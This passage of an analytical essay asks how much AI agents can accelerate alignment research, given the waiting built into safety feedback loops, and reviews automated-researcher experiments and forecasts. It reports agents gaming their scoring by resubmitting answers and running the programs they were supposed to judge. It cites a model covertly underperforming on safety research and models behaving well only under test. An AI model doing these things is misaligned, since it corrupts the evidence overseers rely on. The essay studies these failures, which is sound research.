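Finally, a failed trial does much less harm in most capabilities research. If Cursor releases a worse version of Tab, programmers reject more suggestions for an hour or two, and their rejections help train the next version. Anthropic compensated Claude Code's subscribers by resetting their usage limits. A safety researcher can't ethically give suicidal users a chatbot that may encourage suicide just to measure how much worse it is, and no company could compensate them if it harmed them.

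## Judging how much of the safety loop AI can speed up

AI agents can read logs, write tests and try out fixes much faster than people can. But they can't make a rare failure happen sooner, or shorten the months it takes a user to grow dependent on a chatbot. How much AI shortens the loop therefore depends on what share of the time goes to work rather than to waiting for failures to appear.

### Where AI already helps

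| Step | What AI can already do | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| The failure occurs | Audit a new model's replies to past conversations before release | Rare failures, new uses and harm that builds up over weeks |
| Someone notices it | Sort millions of conversations into groups | People have to decide which groups matter |
| Researchers trace it to a cause | Read transcripts and review code | Engineers may have to retrain a model to test a suspected cause |
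| They reproduce it | Build an offline copy of an incident for a few dollars | Someone has to supply lost files or private data |
| They fix it | Propose fixes, train small models and score them | Full-size training, and decisions about side effects |
| They confirm the fix | Grade replies from live use | Users have to hold enough new conversations |

*Alignment is not solved*, an essay on alignment work at Anthropic, reports that Claude took on more and more of the research during 2025. Claude came to write almost all of the research code and do most of the transcript reading, and it could run standard evaluations mostly by itself.

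Some of the remaining delays come from waiting for people to make decisions. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff correctly traced odd network activity to their own evaluation and let the run continue. A faster investigation would not have changed that decision. A company can shorten such delays by deciding in advance how it will respond, as OpenAI later did with its 30-minute rule for severe alerts.

Other delays come from waiting for people to use the model. If a developer needs 300,000 conversations to rule out a failure, or eight weeks of use to see a harm develop, neither more staff nor better models will shorten the wait. The developer can collect conversations sooner by giving the new version to more users, but that exposes more people to the risk.

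### Why waiting limits the gain

Let L be the loop time and W the part of it that consists of waiting. If AI does everything else k times as fast, the whole loop becomes

L / (W + (L − W) / k)

times as fast. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. All the calculations under this heading are illustrative.

Suppose a loop takes 90 days, 60 of them spent waiting. If AI makes the other 30 days of work ten times faster, they shrink to 3 and the loop takes 63 days, a 1.4-fold speedup. With the same tenfold improvement in the work, a 10-day loop with only 1 day of waiting shrinks to 1.9 days, a 5.3-fold speedup.

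The same AI help therefore makes the short loop 33 times as fast as the long one, up from 9 times. Over a year, researchers who have to finish one loop before starting the next could go from 4 long loops to almost 6, or from about 36 short loops to 192.

Better AI wouldn't speed up the long loop much further. Even if the work took no time, the 60-day wait would remain, limiting the speedup to 1.5-fold. Halving the wait to 30 days would help far more. With 3 days of work, the loop would then take 33 days, a 2.7-fold speedup.

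Few real loops divide so neatly. In the invented case of the coding agent that deleted old files, the loop took 37 days, 26 of which were spent noticing, tracing, reproducing and fixing the problem. If AI did that work ten times faster, it would take 2.6 days. The day before the first deletion and the 10 days spent confirming the fix would remain, so the whole loop would take 13.6 days. Most of the improvement would come from noticing the complaints sooner.

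Agents could greatly increase the number of fixes even if each one still took 63 days, because a developer could have them work on fifty failures at once. The wait matters most when researchers need one result before they can choose the next step. This is common in safety work because a fix for one failure can make another worse, and researchers may not find that out until users have tried the corrected model.

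### Two experiments with AI researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tested how well AI does the research itself. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem, which was how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise models smarter than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered,

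(s − w) / (c − w),

where w is the weak teacher's performance, s is the strong model's performance after learning from that teacher, and c is its performance after learning from correct answers. A score of 0 means that the strong model is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the bad teaching did no harm.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The agents used small models that took less than two hours to train, so they could test one idea and try another the same day.

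The gains didn't fully carry over to other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method, developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but worsened results on code. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

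That production trial was small. Wen and colleagues tested one idea, and they suspect that their way of drawing out the model's own preferences was too simple. Anthropic calls the idea the agents' most effective method, but the method that Wen and colleagues describe had scored 0.78 in the original setting, well below the best. The trial shows that a method can more than triple the human score offline and still make no measurable difference to a commercial model. It leaves open whether the best ideas would also fail on large models.

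The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. For example, they could learn a correct answer by changing their prediction for one question, resubmitting everything and checking whether the score went up. On a coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off the results. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, but such checks add human work, which the process was meant to reduce.

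*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's paper on ten known failures, compares a later set of agents with 28 experienced safety researchers. The researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

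The comparison is unfair to the people, because they couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. Even so, the agents can clearly do this kind of search quickly and cheaply. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure.

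The fixes may have made the model worse at following instructions. All ten winning methods lowered its score for this, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They still passed the check for side effects, which could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. No single drop is statistically clear, but ten out of ten is hard to attribute to chance. The fixes may therefore have caused another failure that would appear only after release. Users would probably notice it, since not following instructions was the most common failure in Tang and colleagues' coding sessions.

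Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a much larger model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in Petri, the auditing tool, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

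This time the gain carried over to a production-grade model, but only on the offline measure the agent had used to choose its solution. Chen and colleagues describe such offline evaluations as proxies for misbehaviour in real use. They didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could erode it before release.

The search was also a small part of a full loop. If a developer wanted to confirm this fix with eight weeks of live use, cutting the search from 60 hours to 6 would save just over two days out of two months. The saving would matter more if the first fix failed and the developer had to try many others offline.

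Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow as the easy failures run out. An agent has nothing to optimise when a failure is so new or rare that no benchmark exists for it. Other failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers would need many long runs to observe them reliably. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

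### A forecast for ten research areas

One forecast estimates which kinds of AI research will become ten times faster first. It scores five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for areas that should be easier to speed up with AI. The safety areas average 5.21 and the capabilities areas 6.45. For each factor, the table shows the weight and the averages calculated from the individual scores.

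| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Routine work rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Plenty of data to train on | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 |
| Feedback quality | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| A shortage of labour rather than computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 |

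The gap between the fields is the weighted average of the differences. The weighted differences add up to 10.66 and the weights to 8.6, so the gap is 10.66 / 8.6 = 1.24. Feedback quality alone contributes 2.5 × 4.07 = 10.18 of the 10.66. As an illustration, dropping that factor leaves a gap of 0.48 / 6.1, or about 0.08. On these scores, safety research would be almost as easy to speed up as capabilities research if feedback quality were ignored.

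That result depends heavily on the labour factor. Safety research needs more labour than computing power, so it scores well on this factor, which almost cancels its disadvantages on the remaining ones. If the recalculation kept feedback quality and dropped the labour factor instead, the gap would grow to about 3.2.

Feedback quality also covers much more than delay. In the forecast, it measures whether researchers have clear, easily available signs of success. Alignment theory, which studies the problem mathematically and conceptually, scores lowest on this factor, at 1.38, although it rarely involves waiting for users. Its difficulty is knowing whether an idea is right. If delay accounted for half of the difference in feedback quality, removing it would still leave a gap of about 0.65.

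The scores are judgements. The forecaster spent about a week on the project, skimmed papers from each area and combined personal ratings with those of three AI models. The averages also don't show how much the scores overlap. Tests for dangerous capabilities scored 5.93, and AI control, which tries to keep untrustworthy models from doing damage, scored 5.78. Both scored higher than work on better pre-training methods, at 5.37, because a shortage of computing power limits that work.

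The risk of sabotage has a low weight, partly because the forecaster was unsure whether models would deliberately undermine safety research. That weight may be too low. In November, *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) linked to a report that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperforms on safety research tasks. If other models do the same, even the parts of the loop that don't involve waiting will speed up less than they do in capabilities research.

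### What experiments can settle, and who chooses them

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is optimistic about automating a large part of the field, based on how people judge research. People can judge some work by whether a number went up, such as a score on a sycophancy test. Most empirical science also requires interpreting experiments, which people have a good record of doing. Conceptual research, such as working out how a future model might become dangerous, is harder to judge because people can often only think and argue about it.

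Carlsmith counts much of alignment research as ordinary empirical science, with the advantage that experiments on models run at computer speed, while biologists have to wait for cells to grow. AI could therefore do a huge number of alignment experiments, including some on better ways to check conceptual work.

This is right about experiments that involve only a model. Most of Carlsmith's examples are like this, such as tracing the circuits inside a model, or training it to write insecure code and seeing whether it misbehaves elsewhere. The speed advantage disappears when people are part of the experiment. A researcher can have a chatbot repeat a reply in seconds, but a study of emotional dependence has to wait for changes in its participants, much as a medical trial does.

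*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that structural barriers matter more than intelligence in alignment research, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes the more ambitious hope that the main constraint is a lack of capable researchers, and that alignment research will therefore speed up as models become more capable and more dangerous. On that basis, some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

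OpenAI's record supports this. It decided to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra over test results about 17 months after it released the flattering GPT-4o, a gap longer than the whole critical period.

Waiting for evidence would also be a problem in such a period. Six months is enough time for two 90-day loops in a row, or almost three if AI shortens each to 63 days. Researchers could run many projects in parallel, but they would have only two or three chances to learn from users and apply the lesson to the next version.

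Someone also has to decide what to measure. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sees turning vague worries into precise questions as one of the main bottlenecks. In March, Africa did not expect AI to replace human judgement in this work within 18 months. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, treats designing benchmarks as conceptual work, although researchers usually do it alongside their experiments. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, agrees that people have to choose the measures, but points out that they would have more time to do so if AI did the rest.

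The experiment by Chen and colleagues fits this view. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference to the results. But people had already chosen the ten failures, and they had read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark before accepting it. Human judgement may therefore still be essential for getting a good test, even if it adds little once the test exists.

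Some of that work may become easier to automate. An AI model could turn a few transcripts of a new failure into a draft test, so people would only have to check it. But they would still need the first transcripts, which usually come from users when nobody foresaw the failure.

### Late evidence and evidence nobody can safely collect

A developer that follows people for six months can learn whether its chatbot made them lonelier, and can correct the next version. But for some questions about future models, researchers can't wait for the evidence, because it would come only from the disaster they want to prevent.

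In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin describes a trade-off between direct evidence and safe evidence. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but they may die if it doesn't. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict how it will affect patients. A company that wants more productive AI can move gradually towards direct evidence, at some financial and legal risk, and learn from its mistakes. Researchers can't use this approach to find out whether a superintelligence is aligned, because releasing a misaligned one would cause a catastrophe and they couldn't then retrain it.

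This argument doesn't apply to most of the failures that developers have had to correct so far, such as GPT-4o's flattery and the Replit deletion. Harm to suicidal users is a harder case, because developers can't ethically run trials that risk causing more harm, but AI can help them learn as much as possible from each incident.

Carlsmith agrees that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would seize power if it had the chance, but doesn't think this makes experiments inadequate, because people often make good predictions about situations they haven't observed. For example, someone who knows Bob well can be quite confident that Bob won't attack them if they hand him a butcher's knife.

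The comparison is only partly reassuring. People know how humans behave with knives, but nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent models. Bob also has no reason to pretend to be safe until he gets the knife, whereas a model that recognises tests might behave well only while it is being tested. Carlsmith considers AI that subverts tests a crucial problem and thinks experiments can help with it.

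Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about honest mistakes. They focus on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a set of honesty tests implies about a much more powerful model. Researchers could get this seriously wrong even if no AI were trying to deceive them.

AI could make these errors harder to find. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI also makes mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

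Many studies may also share one mistake. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each of ten studies produces a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the studies are independent, the odds of safety are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of danger is about 0.1%. If they all rely on the same assumption and so amount to one study, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the chance of danger is 33%. Ten copies of one AI model are trained on the same data, so they may well share assumptions that nobody has noticed.

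In most sciences, later results expose such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether. Physicists gave up this idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on later results in this way, because an overconfident safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

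The argument is strongest for models that could do irreversible damage, but faster research could also cause trouble with everyday failures. If agents produce ten times as many results while evidence from users arrives only slightly sooner, developers will have many more untested conclusions to rely on. One early mistake could then affect all the work that builds on it.

The formula for loop time doesn't help when direct evidence of a failure would be a catastrophe, because researchers can't safely wait for it. A longer rollout or a 90-day pause wouldn't provide that evidence. Researchers need ways to judge work whose results they can't observe directly, and AI can help them develop these methods.

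Bowkis and colleagues propose practising on problems with known answers. Researchers could give an agent the notes from a finished project that was not in its training data and see whether it reaches the right conclusion. They could also have non-experts supervise an AI on a task that experts can mark. Either exercise could provide safe feedback within days, and AI could run many such exercises. Researchers would still have to judge how well success on these problems predicts success at aligning a superintelligence, and they couldn't check that prediction safely.
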